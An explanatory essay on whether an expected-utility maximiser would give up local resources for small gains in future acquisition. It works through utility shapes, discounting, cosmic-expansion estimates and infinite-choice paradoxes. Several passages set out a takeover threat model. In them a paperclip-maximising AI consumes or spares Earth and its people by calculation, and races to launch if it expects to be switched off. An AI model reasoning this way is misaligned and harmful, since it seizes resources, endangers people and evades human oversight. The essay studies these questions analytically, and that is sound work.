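# Would an expected-utility maximiser give up resources at hand for small expected gains later?

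## The question and the ideas it needs

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Economists and philosophers use the idea to study choice under uncertainty, and writers on artificial intelligence use it to work out how a very capable machine with a fixed goal would behave. A far-sighted agent of this kind has to weigh the resources it controls now against those it may control later, because giving up some now can improve its chances of gaining others later.

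Suppose an agent's only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that exist. It holds one planet that it could turn into paperclips. It has a 50 per cent chance of one day reaching a thousand more planets of the same size, and it can raise that chance to 51 per cent by giving up the planet it holds. That planet is an example of local resources, which are the matter, energy, computing power and time that an agent controls or can take now. The other thousand planets are its future acquisition, the resources it may control later. In the case that matters most to humans, the local resources are the Earth and the Sun's light, and the future acquisition is other stars and galaxies.

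The paperclip maximiser is an old example in writing on AI risk. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined programmers who mistakenly give a machine far more intelligent than any human the top goal of making paperclips. The machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention, on a mailing list. Paperclips suit the example because they carry little emotional charge. The machine is an indifferent AI, meaning that its goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live, and it kills people only because it can use their atoms.

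In Bostrom's story, the machine uses Earth first and then space, so it never has to choose between them. It would have to choose only if what it did with Earth changed its odds of getting the resources in space.

### Expected utility

To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

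EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Suppose each planet is worth one unit of utility to the paperclip agent. If the agent keeps its planet, it has an even chance of ending with 1,001 planets or with 1, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,001 + 0.5 × 1 = 501. If it gives the planet up, it has a 51 per cent chance of 1,000 planets and a 49 per cent chance of none, for an expected utility of 510, so it gives the planet up. The break-even probability is the smallest rise in the chance of a future gain that offsets a given local sacrifice, which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

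This result depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The walker assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without the umbrella, 5 to a dry walk with it, and 0 to a soaking. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should now leave it, even though the outcomes are ranked in the same order. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's choices therefore needs a way to set the utilities that uses more than the agent's ranking of outcomes.

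### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, a lottery being any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and they laid down conditions on those preferences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, there are four:

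- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

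The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

The same approach can be used to measure utility. If having no planets has utility 0 and having a thousand has utility 1, then the utility of a hundred planets is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a hundred planets for certain and a gamble that yields a thousand with probability p and otherwise none. Agents with different values of p can all satisfy the axioms. For an agent with a p of 0.1, a hundred planets have a tenth of the utility of a thousand, while for an agent with a p of 0.75 they have three quarters.

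So the theorem does not imply that utility is linear in resources. Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that expected utility theory assumes neutrality towards risk in utility, but not towards risk in the things that have utility, such as wealth. An expected-utility maximiser can consistently turn down an even bet of £5,000.

The theorem also does not imply that utility is unbounded. The version above covers a finite set of outcomes, so some outcome must have the highest utility. The theorem does not imply that an agent is patient either, because none of the axioms involves time. An outcome can be an entire history of the universe, and an agent may rank histories by the total number of paperclips or care mainly about those made this century.

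The theorem also leaves open whether a real machine would satisfy the axioms. Some writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will, because an agent that breaks the axioms is liable to end up with less of what it wants than it could have had. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, most forcefully for the completeness axiom. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. The agent can protect itself from losing trades by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. A machine with such a gap between its planet and a better chance at a thousand others would have no settled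 answer to the paperclip problem. The essay seems right that the theorem alone cannot rule out such gaps, so results about expected-utility maximisers apply to an AI only to the extent that it chooses like one.

An agent can choose as an expected-utility maximiser would without calculating expected utilities internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent whose choices fit this description will also fit other descriptions, on which it maximises something else. Knowing that the agent's choices fit the description is enough to predict what happens to the planet.

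### Ends and means

The paperclip agent values paperclips for their own sake, and planets only as raw material or as a step towards more of it. In the terms of the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), paperclips are its end goal and acquiring planets is an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, especially resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis qualified support for money, energy and computing power, but warns that the claim that they help with *any* end relies on a good deal of idealisation.

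The value of a means depends on what else the agent could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two plans that begin from the same situation, differ in one action and then follow the same rule for every later choice. The action is better than its alternative if its plan has the higher expected utility, counting what the agent gives up under each plan. So an agent can value resources very highly in general and still give up particular ones, even a planet, because giving them up is the better way to get more.

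The distinction also matters for the shape of utility. An agent might value each paperclip equally and yet gain less from each further planet, if the later ones contain less metal. An agent that wants a single theorem proved may gain a great deal from its first computers and nothing from its billionth. The trade between local resources and future acquisition depends on how utility varies with resources, once both the goal and the means of reaching it are taken into account.

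### Shape, time and risk

Linear utility rises by the same amount with each further unit of resources. With diminishing marginal utility, each further unit adds less than the one before. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money behaves this way: a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, and a pauper cannot. Bounded utility can never exceed some finite ceiling, however many resources the agent has. The paperclip agent's choice, with the same planets and the same odds, comes out differently under the three:

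| Utility of holding n planets | Keeps its planet | Gives it up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: n | 501 | 510 | Give it up |
| Diminishing: square root of n | 16.3 | 16.1 | Keep it |
| Bounded: n, up to a ceiling of 10 | 5.5 | 5.1 | Keep it |

The agent with square-root utility is risk-averse about resources, meaning that it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. Within expected utility theory, this is the same thing as diminishing marginal utility. Some philosophers think the theory conflates two attitudes. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that they value money linearly, but one accepts an even bet of £100 while the other refuses it simply because they dislike gambling. An AI with such a dislike would fall outside the theory, and the shape of its utility would not be enough to predict its choice.

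The choice also depends on the agent's horizon and discount rate. The horizon is the furthest time whose outcomes affect the agent's choice, so an agent with a horizon of a century ignores planets it could reach only in a millennium. The discount rate is how much less the agent values utility for each year it is delayed. At 1 per cent a year, a paperclip made in a thousand years counts for about 1/21,000 as much as one made today. If the thousand planets lie that far in the future, even the agent with linear utility keeps the one it has.

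### Two ways to give up a planet

An agent can "give up" the planet in two ways. It can invest local resources, which means using them up to gain more later, or it can spare them, which means leaving them untouched.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out in some detail how dismantling Mercury could provide the means to reach other galaxies. Automatic machinery starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, which power it to mine the surface and throw material into orbit. The material becomes more solar collectors, which power faster mining. On their assumptions, Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. Launching self-copying probes at every galaxy within their range then takes at most about six hours of the Sun's output. If the paperclip agent treats its own planet this way, it makes no paperclips there and instead turns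 the planet into collectors and probes so that it might make paperclips elsewhere.

If people live on the same planet and can damage the launch equipment when attacked, the agent might do better to leave the planet alone and build its collectors from lifeless rock further out, even if that takes an extra year. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) defines the affectable universe as the region that a signal sent from here today could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and the expansion of space carries some three of them out of reach each year, a loss of roughly one part in 5 billion. A year's delay therefore makes up for that loss if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Ord was considering when a civilisation should set out, but the same calculation applies to a machine that values every galaxy equally. Even a very small risk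 of sabotage could be reason enough for such a machine to spare the planet.

In both cases the agent forgoes the paperclips it could have made from the planet for the sake of the galaxies. If it invests the planet, everyone living there dies, but if it spares the planet, they survive for as long as its reason for restraint lasts. The inhabitants therefore cannot infer their prospects from the statement that a machine "would sacrifice the planet for the future". Learning that it would refuse the sacrifice should not reassure them either, since an agent that refuses may turn the planet into paperclips at once.

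### What the answer depends on

Whether an expected-utility maximiser would give up resources at hand for small expected gains later depends on the shape of its utility function, its patience, its attitude to risk, and what it can do with those resources. The first three are properties of the agent, while the last depends on physics and on any other agents present.

It is also the hardest to guess. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) asks whether an expanding civilisation would rationally spend most of its resources on expansion or leave a large share for consumption. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that competition between settlers would push them to spend more and more on expansion, which he called burning the cosmic commons. The Mercury calculation suggests that expansion could take far less, since a few hours of sunlight would be enough to send probes to every accessible galaxy, and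 the other planets would be left intact. But this assumes that the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tons, the upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the same launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight, depending on the type of rocket. If the light probes work and no rival is racing for the same galaxies, the agent soon has no use for a second planet.

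## The terms of the trade when utility is linear

An agent with linear utility cares only about the average amount of resources it can expect to end up with, so a few lines of algebra give the terms of the trade. Let L be the local resources it holds and F the future acquisition. Let p be its chance of getting F if it keeps L, and let Δ be the amount by which giving up L raises that chance. If the agent keeps L whether or not it also gets F, its two options are worth:

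Keep: L + pF

Give up: (p + Δ)F = pF + ΔF

The term pF appears in both, so the agent should give up L whenever ΔF is greater than L, or in other words whenever

Δ > L/F

The break-even increase in probability is therefore the size of the holding divided by the size of the prize, which is why it was a tenth of a percentage point when the agent risked one planet for a thousand. The starting probability does not matter, so the agent would give up as much to go from 1 per cent to 2 per cent as to go from 90 per cent to 91 per cent.

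If the agent would also lose its planet by failing, perhaps because a rival would destroy it, then keeping the planet is worth only p(F + L), and the break-even probability falls to pL/F. An agent that is unsure of F should use its expected value. If the agent thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the thousand planets exist, the expected value is ten, and the break-even probability rises to a tenth.

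A sacrifice can also buy time. Suppose that the prize shrinks by a fraction r for every year the agent waits before setting out. Leaving t years sooner then adds prtF to what it can expect, so the sacrifice pays if

t > L/(prF)

If the thousand planets were slipping out of reach at 1 per cent a year, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting them would give up its own planet to leave about ten weeks sooner. Waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than it shrinks the prize. An increase from 50 to 51 per cent, for example, is a proportional rise of 2 per cent and would justify a wait of a little under two years.

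### How large the prize is

For an agent that starts from Earth, the largest possible F is the affectable universe. Ord calculates that it reaches 16.5 billion light-years in every direction and that its 20 billion or so galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The region's total mass, including the mass equivalent of its energy, is about 10⁵³ kilograms. About 69 per cent of this is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space accelerate. Most of the rest may be useless too, because 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or a very thin plasma between the galaxies.

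The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. That is 6 × 10⁻²⁹ of everything in the region, 2 × 10⁻²⁸ of the matter, and 10⁻²⁶ of the 2 per cent of matter that is neither dark nor spread thinly between galaxies. 10⁻²⁷ is a round figure near the middle of this range. The lower star count gives a similar result: if 10²¹ stars average half the Sun's mass, the Earth's mass is 6 × 10⁻²⁷ of theirs. The upper count cannot be right if the stars are that heavy, because 10²³ of them would weigh as much as everything in the region.

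An agent with linear utility that was confident it could use distant matter would give up the Earth for one extra chance in 10²⁷ of getting the rest. The Earth's share of the reachable matter stays tiny under much less generous assumptions. Ord points out that an agent with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which raises the Earth's share to about 10⁻²⁴. Even if the agent could never leave the Milky Way, which has 250 billion stars, the Earth would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the stellar mass.

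The other local resource in the main example is sunlight. Ord puts the Sun's power at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the combined power of all the stars in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Sun's output is therefore about 10⁻²⁰ of the total. This fraction is ten million times the Earth's share by mass, but it is still very small.

### What a delay costs

On a map that factors out the expansion of space, the edge of the affectable universe moves inwards by about one light-year a year, so the radius shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. The volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, which gives Ord's figure for the yearly loss of roughly one part in 5 billion.

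At that rate, losing 10⁻²⁷ of the affectable universe takes about 0.16 nanoseconds. Across the range of estimates for the Earth's share, the equivalent delay runs from 0.01 to about 1.5 nanoseconds. All the light the Sun will ever give is equivalent to a delay of one to two milliseconds, if its share of the total stays at 10⁻²⁰.

In the table below, the losses for a million years or more come from Ord, and those in the first three rows are calculated from his yearly rate. In the last column, each Earth is taken to be 10⁻²⁷ of the whole.

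| Delay before setting out | Share of the affectable universe lost | The same loss in Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 billion |
| 1 month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 2 × 10²³ |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 8 × 10²⁶ |
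| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | 10²⁷ |

The proportions hardly change for speeds between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. After 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group remain, because their gravity holds them together while space expands around them.

These numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps a constant density. Ord warns that this is not settled. If dark energy is weak enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there is no limit on the number of galaxies an agent could reach. The Earth's share of the resources within reach would be even smaller, and there would be less reason to hurry. If dark energy grows stronger with time, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, so the agent would have a deadline. In 2021 the best measurements of the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density were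 within about 10 per cent of the standard model's value, but they could not exclude either alternative.

Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, came close to the same yearly loss using only one fact about the universe, its age. He argued that because the universe is at least 10 billion years old, the value still within reach should not be falling by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. As Pablo and Leo explain in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the subject, nobody should expect cosmic processes to destroy value much faster than the age of the universe would suggest. Ord's rate is twice Christiano's limit, mainly because a sphere loses volume faster than it loses radius, but the factor of two doesn't affect any of the comparisons here.

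### Bostrom's argument for patience

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated the value lost while the resources of space go unused, which he called astronomical waste. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans counted, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

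Bostrom concluded that safety should come before rapid expansion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's rate strengthens the case for patience, since the affectable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. Pablo and Leo make the same comparison over a decade: the delay forfeits perhaps a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe reduces expected value by a thousandth.

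Bostrom was writing about utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, but the argument applies equally to a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. It assumes that value adds up across places and does not count for less when it comes later, though Bostrom allowed that both conditions could be relaxed somewhat. He also considered a form of utilitarianism that counts only people who already exist or will exist anyway. Its followers have a reason to hurry, because the people alive now will die of old age unless technology advances soon enough to save them. Similarly, a machine whose goal depended on something perishable would have to consider how fast it was perishing, which could be far faster than one part in 5 billion a year.

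The longest delay an agent should accept for more safety also shrinks as the agent becomes safer. An agent that already has a 90 per cent chance of success can improve it by at most ten percentage points, which is worth a wait of about 500 million years. If its chance of failure is only one in a million, removing that risk is worth a wait of about 5,000 years.

### Whether the galaxies are within reach

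All this assumes that an agent starting from one solar system could reach billions of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg make the most detailed case that it could. In their design, fixed guns powered by sunlight launch the probes, so each probe needs fuel only to slow down on arrival. The table gives their results for probes that each carry a 30-gram self-copying machine, assuming that a third of the Sun's output reaches the launchers and that the launchers waste half of it.

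| How the probe brakes | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in range | Total energy (joules) | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

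In the last row, something other than a rocket stops the probe. One possibility is the expansion of space, which gradually slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes. This works best for the most distant targets.

Speed makes far more difference than the launch date. Going from fission to fusion multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, while a delay of ten billion years divides it by five. An agent that could launch fission probes today should therefore be willing to wait ten billion years for fusion, if waiting were the only way to get it and nothing could go wrong in the meantime. In a later paper, Sandberg finds that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86 per cent further if it stops every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again, which brings about six times as much space within range.

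The launch would use only a small share of the solar system's resources. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, a little more than the most energy-intensive set of launches in the table. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of Mercury's mass is suitable for solar collectors, enough to surround the Sun with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. The Earth has about 18 times Mercury's mass, but once collectors surround the Sun, adding metal would not capture more light.

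A second planet would not necessarily speed up the work either. Most of the estimated 31 years for dismantling Mercury comes from a five-year lag between digging up material and having it in orbit as working collectors, and more raw material would not shorten that lag. Starting with more machines would help by skipping some of the early rounds of growth, so an agent in a hurry might value the Earth's factories more than its raw material.

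Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. The fission probe assumes that rockets extract 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from their fuel, while existing reactor designs could reach a little over half. Small shortfalls matter because the fuel needed for braking grows exponentially. Stopping the same 30-gram machine from 99 per cent of light speed takes about 3 kilograms of launch mass with antimatter, more than a billion tonnes with fusion, and nearly 500 times the mass of the Earth with fission.

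Dust has a similar effect. A grain weighing little more than a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the furthest galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to more than 700 trillion. They concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then be problematic.

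There is also indirect evidence against the model. Armstrong and Sandberg developed it to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is at all common. By their count, civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Perhaps no such civilisations existed. Such journeys may also be much harder than the model implies, though Armstrong and Sandberg think this unlikely but do not rule it out.

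An agent with linear utility would not need to settle these questions before deciding about the Earth. If it thought the scheme had a 1 per cent chance of being feasible and expected to gain nothing otherwise, the break-even probability would rise only from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁵. If it could reach the Local Group and nothing beyond, the Earth would make up around 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the resources within reach. The expansion of space would then give it no reason to hurry, since those galaxies are not moving out of reach.

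### Speed against safety

Suppose that investing the Earth would get the agent's probes away a month sooner, while sparing it would avoid a conflict that might stop them from leaving. Sparing it then costs the agent a month's delay and the use of the matter, and pays if

Δ/p > 2 × 10⁻¹¹ + 10⁻²⁷/p

Unless p is minute, the last term is far too small to affect the result. An agent that was otherwise nearly certain to succeed would spare the Earth if this lowered its risk of failure by more than about one part in 60 billion, and would use the planet up if it did not. However long keeping humans alive would delay an AI, the agent's decision depends on that delay and on the danger that humans pose, and hardly at all on the iron and rock it would gain. This also means that the agent cannot be indifferent to small side effects. If it had no safety reason to spare the Earth, saving a single second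 would make up for destroying six billion Earth-sized planets.

Since one part in 60 billion is a very small risk, safety seems likely to outweigh speed in most such comparisons. But this assumes waiting is safe. If the agent has a yearly chance h of losing everything before it launches, each year of delay reduces its expected resources by about h, on top of the one part in 5 billion lost to the retreat of the galaxies. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per decade, the expected loss from the danger is about 500,000 times the loss from the retreat. An agent that expected people to switch it off, or a second machine to attack it, would therefore have good reason to move quickly, even if the retreat of the galaxies gave it none. Whether it should wait depends on whether the extra time lowers the total risk or prolongs it.

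Competition for the same galaxies changes the calculation again. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place, and assumes that neither can take what the other has already claimed, because a defender could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. Even then, a head start matters little against a faster probe. Over a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, travelling one part in a billion faster makes up for leaving a year late. But once both groups have reached the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, the group that left later can no longer catch up.

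Below that limit, Sandberg finds that the group with more resources can send a faster probe to every target its rival chooses, and so take all of them. This is the only case in which the Earth's matter might be worth a great deal to an agent with linear utility. If two machines had divided the solar system almost equally, the mass of one more planet, converted into energy, could determine which of them got the galaxies.

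## When an agent that keeps investing would ever stop

In the choices so far, the agent gave up its resources once. But a successful investment leaves it with more resources, and it may have as good a reason to invest those as it had the first time. A paperclip maximiser could then keep building factories and probes for ever without making a paperclip.

### With a last period

Suppose that in each period an agent can consume any part of its resources and reinvest the rest, which then doubles. For the paperclip agent, consuming a tonne of metal means turning it into paperclips. Reinvesting it means building machines that gather a second tonne, after which the agent can melt the machines down. The agent's utility is its total consumption over all periods, and everything ends after period T.

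We can find the agent's best plan by working backwards from the last period, T. In period T the agent consumes everything, because savings would be of no use afterwards. In period T − 1, a tonne gives one unit of utility if consumed, or two units if reinvested, because it becomes two tonnes in period T. The agent therefore reinvests everything. In period T − 2, a reinvested tonne becomes two tonnes a period later, each worth two units, so reinvesting gives four units and consuming gives one. In general, with k periods left, a tonne is worth 2ᵏ units if the agent reinvests it until period T, and one unit if the agent consumes it immediately. The agent therefore consumes nothing until period T, when it consumes everything.

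If the growth rate is constant, an agent with linear utility saves everything until the end when reinvested resources grow at all, and consumes everything at once when they shrink. If reinvestment is risky, the same rule applies to the expected growth rate. Suppose each round has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the agent's resources and a 40 per cent chance of losing them all. Expected resources still grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so the agent keeps reinvesting. Over 20 rounds it has about one chance in 27,000 of ever consuming anything, but its expected consumption is 38 times what it could have consumed at the start.

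An agent with diminishing marginal utility in each period's consumption spreads its consumption out, because each extra unit it consumes in a period adds less utility than the one before. It shifts consumption between periods until the last unit it consumes today adds twice as much utility as the last unit it consumes tomorrow, since a unit saved today becomes two tomorrow. With linear utility, those two amounts can never be in that ratio, so the agent saves everything for the last period. The table shows the best plans for agents that start with 100 tonnes and have ten periods.

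| Utility of consuming c tonnes in a period | First period | Fifth period | Tenth period | Total consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: c | 0 | 0 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Square root of c | 0.1 | 25 | 25,600 | 34,200 |
| Logarithm of c | 10 | 160 | 5,120 | 10,230 |
| Bounded: a ceiling minus 1/c | 30 | 121 | 684 | 2,260 |

All four agents could have had 51,200 tonnes. The one with bounded utility gives up more than 95 per cent of that to consume something worthwhile in every period.

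### Ramsey's rule

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save if it has no last period and cares about every generation equally. Adding up utility over an endless future gives an infinite total for almost any sensible plan, so the totals cannot rank the plans. Ramsey's way round this was to assume a highest attainable level of utility, which he called Bliss, and to look for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If B is Bliss, U(c) is the utility of consuming at rate c, and marginal utility is what a little more consumption would add, the best plan always satisfies

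saving × marginal utility = B − U(c)

If a nation stopped saving for one day and consumed its whole income, it would gain utility equal to the amount it would have saved multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption. But everything it had planned would happen a day later, so its future would contain one more day at today's level of utility, U(c), and one fewer at Bliss, B. The loss would be B − U(c). If the gain were larger than the loss, the nation would be saving too much, and if it were smaller, too little.

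Under the bounded utility in the table's last row, U(c) = B − 1/c, a nation with an income of 100 a year should save half of it. If it consumes 50, its shortfall from Bliss is 1/50, or 0.02, and its marginal utility is 1/50², or 0.0004. Dividing the shortfall by the marginal utility gives a saving of 50, which is the income it has left. It should still save half when its income has grown to a million. The rate of return doesn't appear in the rule, so this holds for any steady positive return.

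How much the nation saves depends heavily on how fast utility approaches its ceiling as consumption, c, rises. If the shortfall is 1/c^4, the rule requires saving a fifth of income, and if it is 1/c^0.01, the rule requires saving 99 per cent. In the limiting case, logarithmic utility, the rule breaks down because there is no ceiling, and the recommended share rises to 100 per cent. Similarly, the logarithmic agent in the ten-period plan consumes a tenth of its holdings at the start. With a thousand periods it would consume a thousandth, and the share approaches zero as the number of periods grows without limit. Diminishing marginal utility spreads consumption out, but by itself it does not guarantee that an agent with no last period will ever begin to consume.

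### Without a last period

Without period T, the agent with linear utility has no best time to stop. If it holds one tonne and plans to consume everything after n periods, it gets 2ⁿ tonnes, but waiting one more period would double that. If it never stops, it gets nothing, which is worse than consuming its one tonne at the start. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which a series of choices, each apparently reasonable, approaches a limit whose utility is far below the level that the utilities in the series approach.

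In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock illustrated the problem with a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever, and asked when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). There is no best day to open it, because the wine will always be better later. This is true even if the wine only approaches some perfect flavour without reaching it. The problem disappears if the agent can get the most it could want, so an agent that wants only ten planets can stop when it has ten.

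Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) collected several such cases in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In one of them, God offers a man in Purgatory two extra days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. He accepts every evening and never leaves Hell. They argue that he goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The investing agent could make the same mistake, since doubling its metal is worthwhile only if it will one day use the metal.

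Correcting the mistake still leaves the agent without a plan, because an agent that always does what is best given an accurate forecast of its own behaviour has no consistent forecast to make. It does better to wait if it expects to consume everything next period, but it should consume everything now if it expects never to consume anything. If it predicts that it will stop on a particular date, then when that date comes it will do better to wait for the next date on which it would stop. If there is no such date, its later selves never stop, even though they would gain by stopping.

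Arntzenius and colleagues showed the difficulty more clearly with a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve that she may take any she likes, but that God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Eve cares most about staying and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she does better to take the first piece whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still stays, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled whether or not she takes the first. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

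### Three proposed answers

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's inference for the case where Eve must choose the whole set of pieces at once. If the number of pieces is finite, an option that is better whatever else she does must be part of the best overall choice, but with infinitely many pieces there may be no best overall choice, so the inference fails. If she must instead decide piece by piece, they recommend that she bind herself in advance, say to taking only the first million pieces. Just intending to stop there would not help, because after a million pieces she would have good reason to take another.

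On their view, someone who cannot bind herself and is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices is rationally required to take every piece. They accept this conclusion and blame her inability to bind herself rather than her reasoning. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and should be rejected. It seems odd to recommend a rule while admitting that it ruins anyone who has nothing else to rely on. But a machine may be better placed than Eve, because it could rewrite its program to stop on a certain date.

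The binding would have to be very secure. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of slipping at each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. The same kind of unreliability would help the investing agent, because a small fixed chance of consuming everything in each period would make it certain to stop eventually. It could even toss a coin each period and consume everything on heads. That plan has infinite expected value, because the chance of reaching each later period halves while the holding doubles. But if heads came up in the third period, the agent would have only four tonnes and would want to ignore the coin.

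An agent that binds itself to a stopping date still has no best date to choose, because a later one would always be better. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to God offering someone any finite lifespan they name. If the utility of a longer life approaches a ceiling, they advise naming a very large number of years, which gets close to the ceiling. If utility is linear, they can only rank the options, with two years better than one and three better than two.

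The agent might therefore settle for an amount that is good enough. *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) explains how this differs from a more careful form of maximising. Someone searching for a better option is still maximising if they stop because further search would use up more than it is likely to gain. Someone who stops because the option in hand is satisfactory is following a different rule, even if both stop at the same point. In the doubling case, another period always brings a net gain, so a maximiser never has a reason to stop, whereas an agent with a threshold stops as soon as it reaches that amount.

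Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that hardly any real plan is the best one, because one can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps towards another goal. An office robot's plan to deliver a document is inferior to a plan to deliver it and then recharge its battery. In *Publications* (2013), describing his book *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock advised finding good plans and improving them as better ones come along. This is sensible for a robot that has to act with limited time to think. But the investing agent again faces endless postponement, because "consume next period" always improves on "consume now". It can avoid this only by sometimes refusing an improvement that it can see, and then it is no longer maximising expected utility.

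The remaining option is to deny that such choices can arise. Decision theorists could exclude problems with infinitely many options, or insist that rational agents have bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues regard such bans as arbitrary and would accept them only as a last resort. Bounding utility would not be enough, as the wine example shows. A physical argument that the choices must end would be much more convincing than a ban.

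### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off for ever when waiting brings no gain. This version of the problem comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents should reason about themselves and the world. Yudkowsky described it in a 2013 note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, and the AI safety researchers Fallenstein and Soares developed it in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014).

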